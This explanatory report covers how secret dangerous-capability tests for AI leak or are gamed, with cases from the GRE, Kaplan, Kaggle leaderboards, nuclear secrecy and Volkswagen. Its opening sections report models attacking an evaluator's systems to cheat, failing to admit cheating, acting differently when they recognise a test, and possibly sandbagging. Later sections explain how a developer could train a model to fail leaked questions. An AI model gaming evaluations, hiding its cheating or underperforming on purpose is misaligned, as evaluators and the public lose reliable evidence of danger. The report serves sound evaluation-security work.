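In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. It got no information, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

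Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to trying to cheat. They described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI adds that cheating can invalidate a whole evaluation, and that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Recognising a test without knowing the answers

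A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions or answers. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can lower a score, whereas stolen answers raise it. If the hotel-safe chatbot finds six reference answers that it could not have worked out, its true score of 58 becomes 64, and the developer delays a release unnecessarily. But a chatbot that could score 64 may score 50 and go on sale if it recognises the test and holds back.

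Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five closed questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers coded an answer *v* as 1 if it pointed to a test and 0 if it pointed to real use, and averaged the *K* answers:

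P(eval) = (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>K</sub>) / *K*.

If four out of five answers pointed to a test, the record scored 0.8. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

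These figures show how well models can classify a record when asked, but not how often they think about the possibility unprompted. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied that question at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings, not whether they had dangerous capabilities.

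According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model. They also wrote this, wrongly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

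The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. Infobae reports that agents succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also experimented with telling agents about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose and stating a wrong one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

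A small experiment on one of Anthropic's models seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may agree. The author calls the work very tentative.

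*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed evidence. In several studies, models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, but in another, adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers of open-weight models.

The main worry for dangerous-capability tests is that a model will "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

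### Why hiding the questions does not hide the test

Even if every question is secret, a model can recognise a test from its form. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour as signs of a test. A model can notice these without having seen the test before. In the hotel-safe test, the chatbot receives 100 tidy questions about one make of lock in a single afternoon, which no guest would send. A parallel form would have the same problem because the evaluator writes it to the same specification.

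Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by starting from real conversations. OpenAI does this with records from which it has removed identifying details, but another model has to simulate some of the tools' responses, and mistakes in those can still reveal that it is a test. A setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI observed more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

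OpenAI could measure the gap between test and real behaviour because it had records of agents responding to warnings in ordinary work. An evaluator testing whether a model will help with a pathogen attack has no comparable records of real attacks, so it can't check in the same way whether a low score is genuine.

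## Reconstructing a secret test from scores, decisions and public knowledge

People can reconstruct parts of a secret test even if the evaluator prevents leaks and keeps the answers out of the model's reach. Test-takers remember questions, developers see their scores, and the public sees which models are released and which are delayed. Anyone who collects enough of these fragments can start to work out the rest. There appears to be no published account of this happening to a dangerous-capability test, so the evidence comes from an admissions exam, machine-learning competitions and the history of nuclear secrets.

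### Collecting questions from repeated sittings

Some tests draw the questions for each sitting at random from a larger pool. Suppose the pool has *N* questions, each sitting uses *k* of them, and each test-taker remembers a share *r* of what they saw. The chance that one sitting gives away a particular question is *kr*/*N*, so the chance that the question is still secret after *s* sittings is (1 − *kr*/*N*)<sup>*s*</sup>. If the test-takers combine what they remember, then on average

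share of the pool recovered = 1 − (1 − *kr*/*N*)<sup>*s*</sup>.

The table assumes a pool of 500 questions with 50 in each sitting. The middle column is for people who remember 60% of what they see. The last column is for a computer that records everything, as a developer's server could if the developer hosts its own model.

| Sittings | Recovered from memory (*r* = 0.6) | Recovered from complete records (*r* = 1) |
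|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 27% | 41% |
| 10 | 46% | 65% |
| 25 | 79% | 93% |

The first few sittings expose the most new questions, because later ones increasingly repeat questions that somebody has already remembered. If the evaluator sends every question to every model, as in the hotel-safe test, *k* equals *N* and a single recorded sitting exposes the whole set.

### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

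The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an entrance test for American graduate schools. In November 1993 its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced a computer version that chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Candidates could take it on almost any day, so people who had already taken it could tell others what to expect. In May 1994 ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that it was using many pools of questions at once. Judge Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, found this assurance "ill-founded". ETS had used one pool continuously until it switched to a second in October 1994.

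The test-preparation company Kaplan showed how weak this was. Four of its staff took the test around August 1994, and three more took it between late October and mid-November. José Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, found that the questions those three remembered overlapped heavily. Kaplan then sent 15 more employees in different parts of the country to take the test. Ferreira used their reports to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use, which Kaplan gave to ETS in December.

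Kaplan claimed that its staff had collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If that is right, the pool held between 250 and 290 questions. Eighteen of the 22 employees took the test after ETS had switched pools. By the formula, 18 people would recover 75% of a pool if each remembered about 7% of it, or 20 questions. A person with an ordinary memory could easily do that, and Ferreira said he had only told people to remember what they could.

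ETS's president allegedly replied that the questions were old. Two more Kaplan employees took the test and saw the same questions. ETS then suspended the computer test for the last week of December and offered it on fewer days until August 1995. It also began to rotate its question pools and write new pools faster. It studied how much candidates' tests overlapped, how easily people could memorise questions, how much knowing them in advance helped, and how to spot suspicious patterns of answers.

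A year before the launch, two ETS test developers warned that candidates might memorise parts of the question pool and combine them, according to court documents quoted in *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group that campaigns against standardised tests. Another test designer wrote that no control on how often questions appear could stop an organised group.

ETS thanked Kaplan at first, but sued it within weeks for breach of copyright. Motz wrote that no reasonable person would have blamed Kaplan for just reporting the weakness, but that its later publicity campaign might have made its use of the questions unfair. He left that question for a trial, which never took place. Viadero (1998) reported in *Education Week* that in January 1998 Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. An evaluator that wants to hear about weaknesses in its test should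 say in advance how people can report them without risking a lawsuit.

### Shared questions in Asia

Eight years after Kaplan's demonstration, people who had taken the computer test in China, Taiwan and South Korea posted questions from memory on websites for others to study. The average verbal score rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). Nobody knows how many candidates used the sites, but if half of those in China did, they would have gained an average of about 200 points.

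American graduate deans helped expose the problem by complaining that some applicants' English was much worse than their scores. ETS investigated for a year. The chairwoman of the GRE board said it compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in places where the sites were based or easy to reach (CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*). ETS would not say when the answers first appeared or when it noticed the scores rising.

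*中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on the Chinese education network CERNET, reproduces the press release in which ETS announced it would suspend the computer test in China, Taiwan and South Korea from 1 October 2002. Candidates there could instead take a paper test on two dates, and ETS would retire each paper after one use. The change affected about 55,000 candidates a year, including those who had never visited the sites. ETS kept the computer test everywhere else, although anyone who could read Chinese or Korean could still look up the questions.

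ETS later planned to go further by using each question only once and having every candidate in the world start at the same moment, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test*. The test would also grow from two and a half hours to more than four. The single-use questions and shared start time would have stopped candidates from passing on questions, but GRE officials held the new format back because they could not guarantee that everyone would be able to take it (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education).

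### Why a bigger pool helps less than it should

According to the formula, doubling the pool roughly doubles the number of sittings needed to recover a given share of it. Real pools give less protection. The formula assumes that every question is equally likely to appear, but a program that adapts to the candidate picks the questions that reveal most about ability, so it uses some of them repeatedly. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that with the controls then in use, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which no test owner could afford.

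Suppose half of each 50-question sitting comes from 50 favourites and the other half from the remaining 450 questions. Ten people who remember 60% of what they see will recover 97% of the favourites and 29% of the rest. Together that is about 36% of the pool, less than the 46% in the table, but the next candidate will already know about 31 of the 50 questions, compared with 23 if the program had drawn them evenly. If the evaluator adds 500 more questions and keeps the same favourites, the next candidate will still know 28.

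*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) found that organised thieves can do very severe damage, especially if they take the test soon after a pool of questions comes into use. Questions stolen early stay useful for longer. Of the three selection methods the paper compared, the most vulnerable was one that picks the most informative question available, even with a control on how often each question appears.

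An evaluator can check for this weakness before anyone takes the test. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, by Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, derives the average overlap between two sittings from how often each question appears. In the example, two sittings share on average 5 of their 50 questions with even draws and about 14 with the 50 favourites.

To defend against this, the evaluator should limit sittings as well as questions. It should draw questions evenly, rotate several pools, and decide in advance how many sittings each pool can serve before a new one replaces it. That number can be very low if the host records everything. In the table's last column, two sittings expose 19% of the pool, so an evaluator that wants to keep 80% of its questions secret has to stop after two.

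### Learning the answers from repeated scores

A developer that already has the questions can use its scores to work out the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this in machine-learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. Competitors get cases without the correct answers and submit predictions as often as the rules allow. After each attempt they see a score, which they can use to choose the next attempt.

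Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and a developer fills in answer sheets at random. A sheet will typically score about 13 points above or below 500. The evaluator reports each sheet's score, and the developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, which turns a 487 into a 513. After 100 attempts, the developer has 100 sheets, each with slightly more right answers than wrong ones. For each question, it then picks the answer that most of the sheets give.

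The combined sheet will score about 60%. The developer has learned nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on fresh questions. With 400 random sheets, the score on the old questions would reach about 69%. Blum and Hardt use a slightly weaker version that discards the low-scoring sheets and would give about 57% after 100 attempts. They prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* here is the number of attempts and *n* the number of questions. Scores therefore inflate more slowly on a longer test. With 4,000 questions, the combined sheet from 100 attempts would score only about 55%.

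They also ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the published score. The final sheet scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how reusing a hidden test set can bias its results. The set gives a fair estimate of a model's ability as long as nothing about the model depends on the set. Once a developer changes the model because of a score, the next version does depend on it, even if no one intended to cheat. A team that tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for ability and partly for luck on those particular questions.

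Real competitions suggest that the damage is often small when nobody is attacking the test. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from about 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and found little sign that competitors had fitted their predictions to the public questions.

On a dangerous-capability test, the developer usually wants a low score. It could get one without a clever attack by making the model answer every question wrongly, but that would look suspicious. With detailed feedback, it could instead train the model to fail just enough questions to score 59 rather than 64. The random-sheet attack is less of a threat to open-ended questions, because a random answer is almost never right.

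### Giving away less with each score

The simplest remedy is to report less precise scores, but slight rounding gives little protection. If the evaluator reports the exact number of right answers, a developer that can submit any answers it likes can change one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 attempts it will have the entire key. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage point barely slows this down. Suppose a sheet has 504 right answers, reported as 50%. Correcting a wrong answer makes 505, which rounds to 51%, while changing a right answer to a wrong one leaves the reported score at 50%, so each change still reveals an answer. The developer can find a sheet that is one right answer short of a higher reported score in a dozen or so extra attempts, by changing answers in batches until the reported score jumps and then narrowing down which change caused it. The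 random sheets also still work, because about three-quarters of them get a reported score above or below 50%.

Blum and Hardt propose a rule they call the Ladder. The organiser reveals a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the first version scores 52. If the second scores 54, the competitor sees 52 again. If the third scores 56, the competitor sees 56. This weakens the random-sheet attack because, even without a margin, only about five of 100 random sheets will on average beat all the earlier ones, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the other 95.

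The Ladder's guarantee holds for any strategy a competitor might use, and its limit on the error grows in proportion to (log(*k*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore raises that limit by only about a quarter, while the error under Kaggle's usual rule could grow tenfold. The Ladder also barely changed the ranking in the photo contest, so honest competitors would have lost little. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would have to reverse the rule and reveal a new score only if it was clearly lower than the lowest so far.

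The guarantee weakens when one competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore treat a developer, its subsidiaries and any partner that shares results with it as one test-taker.

Dwork and colleagues offer another method, the reusable holdout, for analysts who also have their own practice data. The analyst works on an open training set and can consult the hidden set only through a program. If the two sets give similar results, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If they differ, it returns the hidden-set result with calibrated random noise added. In the hotel-safe test, the developer would get 100 practice questions and report that its chatbot scored 55 on them. The evaluator would answer only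 "close enough" unless the hidden score was very different. The program can answer very many honest queries because only disagreements count towards its limit.

Another argument in the same paper shows how much short answers protect a test. If the evaluator's feedback so far fits into *b* bits (yes/no answers), the developer can have received at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different messages, and the risk that the test gives a badly wrong result for the developer's next model grows by a factor of at most 2<sup>*b*</sup>. If a test has 1,000 questions chosen at random from all those the evaluator might have asked, the chance that its score is off by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 4 in a billion for a model built without feedback. Ten pass/fail answers have 1,024 possible combinations, which raises the limit to about 4 in a million. One exact score out of 1,000 carries about as much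 information as those ten answers, and 100 exact scores carry so much that the guarantee becomes worthless.

The evaluator should therefore set a limit on feedback before the first test and count everything it tells the developer against that limit, including informal hints. It should add noise only to the score it reports to the developer, and use the exact score for the decision. If the decision used the noisy score, a model that scored 64 could go on sale because the noise happened to take 5 points off. With limited feedback, a developer that is honestly trying to remove a dangerous ability learns little about where it has failed, which is a good reason to give it practice questions on the same subjects.

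### Working out a threshold from decisions

Even if an evaluator reports no scores, its decisions can reveal the threshold to a developer that knows or can estimate how its models performed. If a model that scored 52 went on sale and one that scored 70 did not, the threshold is above 52 and no higher than 70. Each new decision about a model that scored inside that range narrows it.

Suppose nine models' scores and the threshold are ten random points on a 100-point scale, each equally likely to fall anywhere. They divide the scale into 11 stretches with an average length of 100/11, or about 9 points. The threshold has one stretch on each side, so the expected gap between the nearest scores below and above it is about 18 points. (If there is no score on one side, the gap extends to that end of the scale.) In general, the expected gap with *m* scores is 2/(*m* + 2) of the scale.

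| Random outcomes | Expected gap around the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 points |
| 3 | 40 points |
| 9 | 18 points |
| 19 | 10 points |

Outsiders who wait for releases therefore learn much more slowly than a developer that can choose its next score. The developer can submit a version that scores 50, then one that scores 25 or 75 depending on the outcome, and keep halving the range. Seven submissions are enough to find a whole-number threshold between 1 and 100. The developer could produce these versions by deliberately weakening a model in steps, if it had a practice test good enough to predict their scores.

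In practice the cutoff is harder to infer, because most evaluators have more than one criterion. If the hotel-safe evaluator also tests the chatbot on picking door locks, a delayed release may have nothing to do with its score on safes. Someone may also use judgement, for example by allowing the release of a model that scored 62 because its safeguards are unusually good. There is then no exact cutoff to find, only a range of scores in which delays become more likely.

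The threshold may also move. Suppose a model that scored 58 went on sale in spring and one that scored 56 was delayed in autumn. An outsider can't tell whether the evaluator lowered the threshold from 60 to 55 or the second developer had trouble with its servers. Real scores also aren't evenly spread. If the first nine models all score between 20 and 40 and all pass, outsiders learn only that the threshold is above 40.

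Outsiders usually lack the scores too, as with the classified US benchmark. They could use a model's scores on public hacking tests instead, but these may be a poor match for its scores on the classified test.

The best defence is usually to publish the threshold, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, and to protect the questions that would let a developer aim just below it. An evaluator that has to hide the threshold should limit how often a developer can resubmit, and should ask the developer what has changed in each new version. It could also pick a new threshold at random for each test from a range such as 50 to 60, which could only make the test stricter because 60 was the highest safe value. Changing the threshold spoils the halving method, but it will delay some models that a fixed threshold of 60 would have let through.

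### The Nth Country Experiment

Someone who has never taken a secret test or seen a result may still be able to work out parts of it from published facts. The best-known trial of this kind began in 1964, when the Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources alone. The laboratory's managers wanted to know what an "Nth country", the next to seek the bomb, could do without stolen secrets. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

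The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the laboratory tried to keep its own knowledge out of the experiment. The physicists promised to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have revealed whether they were on the right track.

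The work took three years instead of the planned one. The physicists didn't learn that they had succeeded until after their final briefing at Livermore, when a laboratory official told them that their weapon would have worked. Everything they wrote was secret as soon as they wrote it. Before releasing the reports, government reviewers removed the main conclusions and the whole list of unclassified publications that the physicists had consulted. Anyone could read those publications, but a reader could use the list to find the ones that mattered.

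The experiment doesn't show that anyone using public sources could have done the same. According to the laboratory's James Frank, the designers were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They could also use the laboratory's computers. Building a weapon takes nuclear material as well as a design, and the National Security Archive still considers access to that material the most significant barrier.

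They also knew from the start that the problem had a solution. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project. Groves said in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off, and that this told the world's scientists more than anything else could. An evaluator that announces that a chatbot can coach beginners through a dangerous task gives away the same kind of secret, even if it publishes none of the questions.

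### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from publishing Howard Morland's "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", which the government said contained nuclear secrets. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March. On 28 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), he granted a longer injunction until the case could go to trial.

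During the case, physicists at the government's Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and listed published works that they said revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then set out the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and a newspaper published that too. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the article came out in November.

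It is less clear how much had been revealed. Christianson writes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that none of the articles contained much more than a general description, and all lacked the technical detail needed to design a weapon. But the government had made matters worse for itself. Anyone can infer from a lawsuit that the author is probably close to the truth, much as the physicists at Livermore could have from a raised eyebrow. Classifying a list of published works has a similar effect once the list becomes public.

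### How harmless facts add up

Each fact about a secret rules out some possibilities, and several facts together may leave only one. Suppose the hotel-safe evaluator won't say which of the 1,024 makes on the market it is testing. A published summary mentions an electronic keypad, which a quarter of the makes have. A photograph from the bench trials shows the door opening to the left, which leaves a quarter of those. A purchase notice gives the weight, an invoice names the country of origin, and a job advertisement is for a locksmith who knows a certain type of spring. If each of these three facts also leaves a quarter of the remaining makes, only one is left, because 1,024/4<sup>5</sup> = 1.

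None of the five facts identifies the safe on its own, and five employees may each have approved the release of one without knowing about the others. Facts that overlap rule out fewer safes. If every safe with that type of spring also has a keypad, knowing about the keypad doesn't help someone who has already seen the job advertisement. Outsiders have pieced together some of the rules for using the classified US benchmark in much the same way.

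Randomly chosen details are much harder to infer this way. People may be able to work out from public facts that a test covers room safes, but not which 100 questions the evaluator drew from a pool of 1,000, unless it drew them in a predictable way. Hazardous answers lack this protection, because a skilled locksmith can find the lock's weak point without knowing about the test.

### Why failures stay hidden

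Kaplan, the Livermore physicists and Hansen all succeeded to some extent, but reconstruction is probably harder than their cases suggest. People who fail to work out a secret have little to publish, and people who reach a wrong answer may not know it, since only those who hold the secret can check. The holders have good reason to keep quiet, because denying a wrong guess helps the guesser rule it out.

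Suppose 100 groups try to reconstruct a secret and 10 succeed. If five of the successes and two of the failures become public, outsiders will know of five successes in seven attempts and estimate a success rate of about 71%, when the true rate is 10%. Some successes also stay hidden, particularly if the people who achieved them want to use what they found. The famous cases therefore prove that reconstruction is possible, but an evaluator can't tell from them how often it works.

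An evaluator can find out how much outsiders could reconstruct by running its own version of the Nth Country Experiment. It could give a few capable people everything it has published, including job advertisements and purchase notices, and a month to write down what they think the test contains. They should communicate with the evaluator only in writing and learn the result only at the end. Someone who knows the real criteria then marks their answer. If they have worked out the test's general design, the evaluator can remove whichever facts it still controls, or accept that the design is no longer secret and rely on the random choice of questions.

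One person should also keep a list of every fact the organisation has released about the test, and check each new fact against the list before it goes out. When outsiders publish guesses, the evaluator should give the same refusal to comment whether the guesses are right or wrong. It has to do this from the first guess, because refusing to comment on one guess after denying several others confirms that this one is right.

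## Estimating the chance and the cost of exposure

An evaluator can't close every route by which its criteria might get out, and each precaution costs money or makes the test harder to check. To decide which precautions are worth having, it needs a rough estimate of what exposure would cost. For each layer of the criteria, it can estimate the chance that the layer gets out, then how much more often the test would lead to a wrong decision, and then the harm that a wrong decision would do:

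expected cost = *p* × (*w* × *H* + *D*).

Here *p* is the chance of exposure, *w* is the added chance of a wrong decision, and *H* is the harm from that decision. *D* is any harm the exposed material does regardless of what the evaluator decides. There appear to be no published figures for these quantities in dangerous-capability tests, so all the numbers for the hotel-safe test are assumptions.

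### The chance that a layer gets out

Suppose 40 people see the hotel-safe questions, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking them. Five organisations hold copies, and each has a 2% chance per year of a break-in or a folder left open to outsiders. The chance that none of this happens in a year, and the questions stay secret, is 0.995<sup>40</sup> × 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 74%. The chance of exposure is therefore about 26% in one year. Over three years it is 1 − 0.74<sup>3</sup>, or about 60%.

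Fewer people need the other layers:

| Layer | People (assumed) | Organisations (assumed) | Exposed within one year | Exposed within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 5 | 26% | 60% |
| Answer key | 15 | 2 | 11% | 29% |
| Details of the scoring rule | 6 | 1 | 5% | 14% |

### A much lower rate for people

The 0.5% is a guess, and the best-known attempt to measure such a rate produced a far smaller number. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. If *N* people kept it for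 *t* years, the lowest yearly rate per person that fits is

*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2/*t*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years, which gives a rate of about 4 in a million. Tuskegee gives nearly the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 staff over six years, gives about 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators.

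The table applies his rates to the 40 people who see the hotel-safe questions, and leaves the organisations at 2%.

| Yearly chance per person | People alone, three years | People and organisations, one year | People and organisations, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (assumed) | 45% | 26% | 60% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) | 0.05% | 10% | 26% |

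The choice of rate also changes what the evaluator should do. At a rate of 0.5%, halving the number of people lowers the yearly chance of exposure from 26% to 18%. At Grimes's lowest rate, halving the number of people changes almost nothing, but cutting the number of organisations from five to two lowers the chance from 10% to 4%.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the group sizes in Grimes's study guesswork, because PRISM might have involved only hundreds or even tens of people. He also found a calculus error. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula. The error doesn't affect a group of constant size, such as the 40 people here.

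The group sizes matter much more. If 30 people knew about PRISM, the same formula gives a rate of 0.41%, a thousand times higher than Grimes's figure and close to the assumed 0.5%. Grimes reports that 28 examiners did the disputed hair analysis in the FBI case, and counting only them gives a rate of 0.44%.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes a similar objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He writes that the number of people in a position to learn a secret has little to do with the size of the institution. He adds that all three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out every secret that people kept. Correcting for that would lower the rate, while counting only those who knew would raise it, and nobody knows which correction is larger.

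Even a perfect count would measure a different kind of leak. The three insiders made wrongdoing public, often at great risk to themselves, while a locksmith doesn't need that kind of courage to mention a question to a friend. Hagen points out that outsiders rarely learn what people tell friends, lovers and relatives. Such a remark wouldn't end a conspiracy, but it could spoil a test if the listener works for a developer. An evaluator should therefore assess plans at both a high and a low leak rate, and be wary of any plan that looks good at only one.

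### Why leaks are not independent

Multiplying the chances is correct only if leaks are independent of each other. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, makes this assumption explicitly and calls the process "memoryless", meaning the risk next year doesn't depend on what happened this year.

People and organisations that handle the same test share many of the same risks. Suppose all five organisations keep the questions on one file-sharing service and could lose them only through a break-in there. The chance that at least one loses them in a year is then 2%, rather than the 10% it would be if their risks were independent. But all five would lose them together, along with anything else on the service. If the evaluator keeps a reserve set with the same people and in the same folder as the main set, a leak of one will probably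 expose both. The chance of losing both sets in a year could then be as high as 26%, compared with about 7% if the arrangements were separate and independent.

Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator thinks its people are either careful, with a 2% yearly chance of exposure overall, or careless, with a 50% chance, and considers both equally likely. The average is 26%, as before. Over three years, the chance of exposure is 6% if they are careful and 88% if they are careless. The average is 47%, lower than the 60% that a constant 26% yearly chance would give. The risk also varies over time, because a question is most useful to a developer just before a big release.

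### From a leak to a wrong decision

A test can clear a dangerous model even if nothing has leaked. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a reassuring result assumes the evaluator thought of every way the model could do harm, chose tasks that indicate the danger, and drew out the model's full ability. They argue that developers should state and justify such assumptions, and that regulators should be able to halt development if the justification is inadequate. An evaluator could add the assumption that nobody who trained the model had seen the questions.

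The harm from exposure is only the extra error it causes. If the secret hotel-safe test clears one in ten dangerous chatbots, and a test whose questions the developer knows clears six in ten, exposure adds five wrong decisions for every ten dangerous chatbots. The evaluator would have wrongly cleared one of the six even if the test had stayed secret.

Leaked answers push the score up. If a chatbot would get a share *s* of the questions right by itself, and has memorised the answers to a random share *f* of them, its expected score is

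*s* + *f*(1 − *s*).

A chatbot with a true score of 50 that has memorised 30 of the 100 answers will score about 65. Memorising only 20 would be enough to reach the threshold of 60. Models don't memorise everything they see, so the measured rise may be smaller. The error is usually a needless delay. But if everyone knows that answers have leaked, a developer whose chatbot really can score 64 may persuade the evaluator to dismiss the result as contamination.

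For a dangerous model, it is worse if the developer knows the questions, even without the answers, because it can train the chatbot to fail or refuse those questions and leave the rest of its ability alone. A chatbot that scores 64 needs to lose only five points to pass. Eight leaked questions would normally be enough, since it gets about two-thirds of the questions right and so would have answered about five of the eight correctly. Its score falls to 59, but a beginner with a screwdriver can still get as much help as before. This breaks one of the assumptions Barnett and Thiergart list, that a model which fails the substitute task will also fail the dangerous one.

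*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that experimenters have made models score low on chosen capability tests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies ways to recover the hidden ability, using tests that include one of hazardous knowledge.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars are the best-documented example of a product tuned to a known test. The company didn't need a leak to write software that detected the official US emissions test, because the procedure was public.

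In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put emissions-measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) did not name the cars, but later slides from the university's emissions centre listed them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 (CAFEE, 2019). The table gives their nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre, for which the limit was about 0.04.

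| Car | Official test cycle | Highway | Los Angeles streets | Mountain road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Passat | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| BMW X5 | No figure reported | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Both Volkswagens passed comfortably in the laboratory. On the mountain road, the Jetta emitted 68 times as much as it had on the official test. The road drives began with a warm engine, which normally emits less than a cold one, so the true gap may have been larger. The BMW also exceeded the limit on the steep road, so some of the excess there can have other causes, but it stayed close to the limit on the other routes.

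Another laboratory test wouldn't have caught the Passat. Thompson and colleagues report that on a second US test cycle it emitted about 97% less than the limit, while the Jetta exceeded the limit by only about 58%. The researchers found the full gap by testing the cars under different conditions. An AI test that uses new questions in an old format could fail in the same way.

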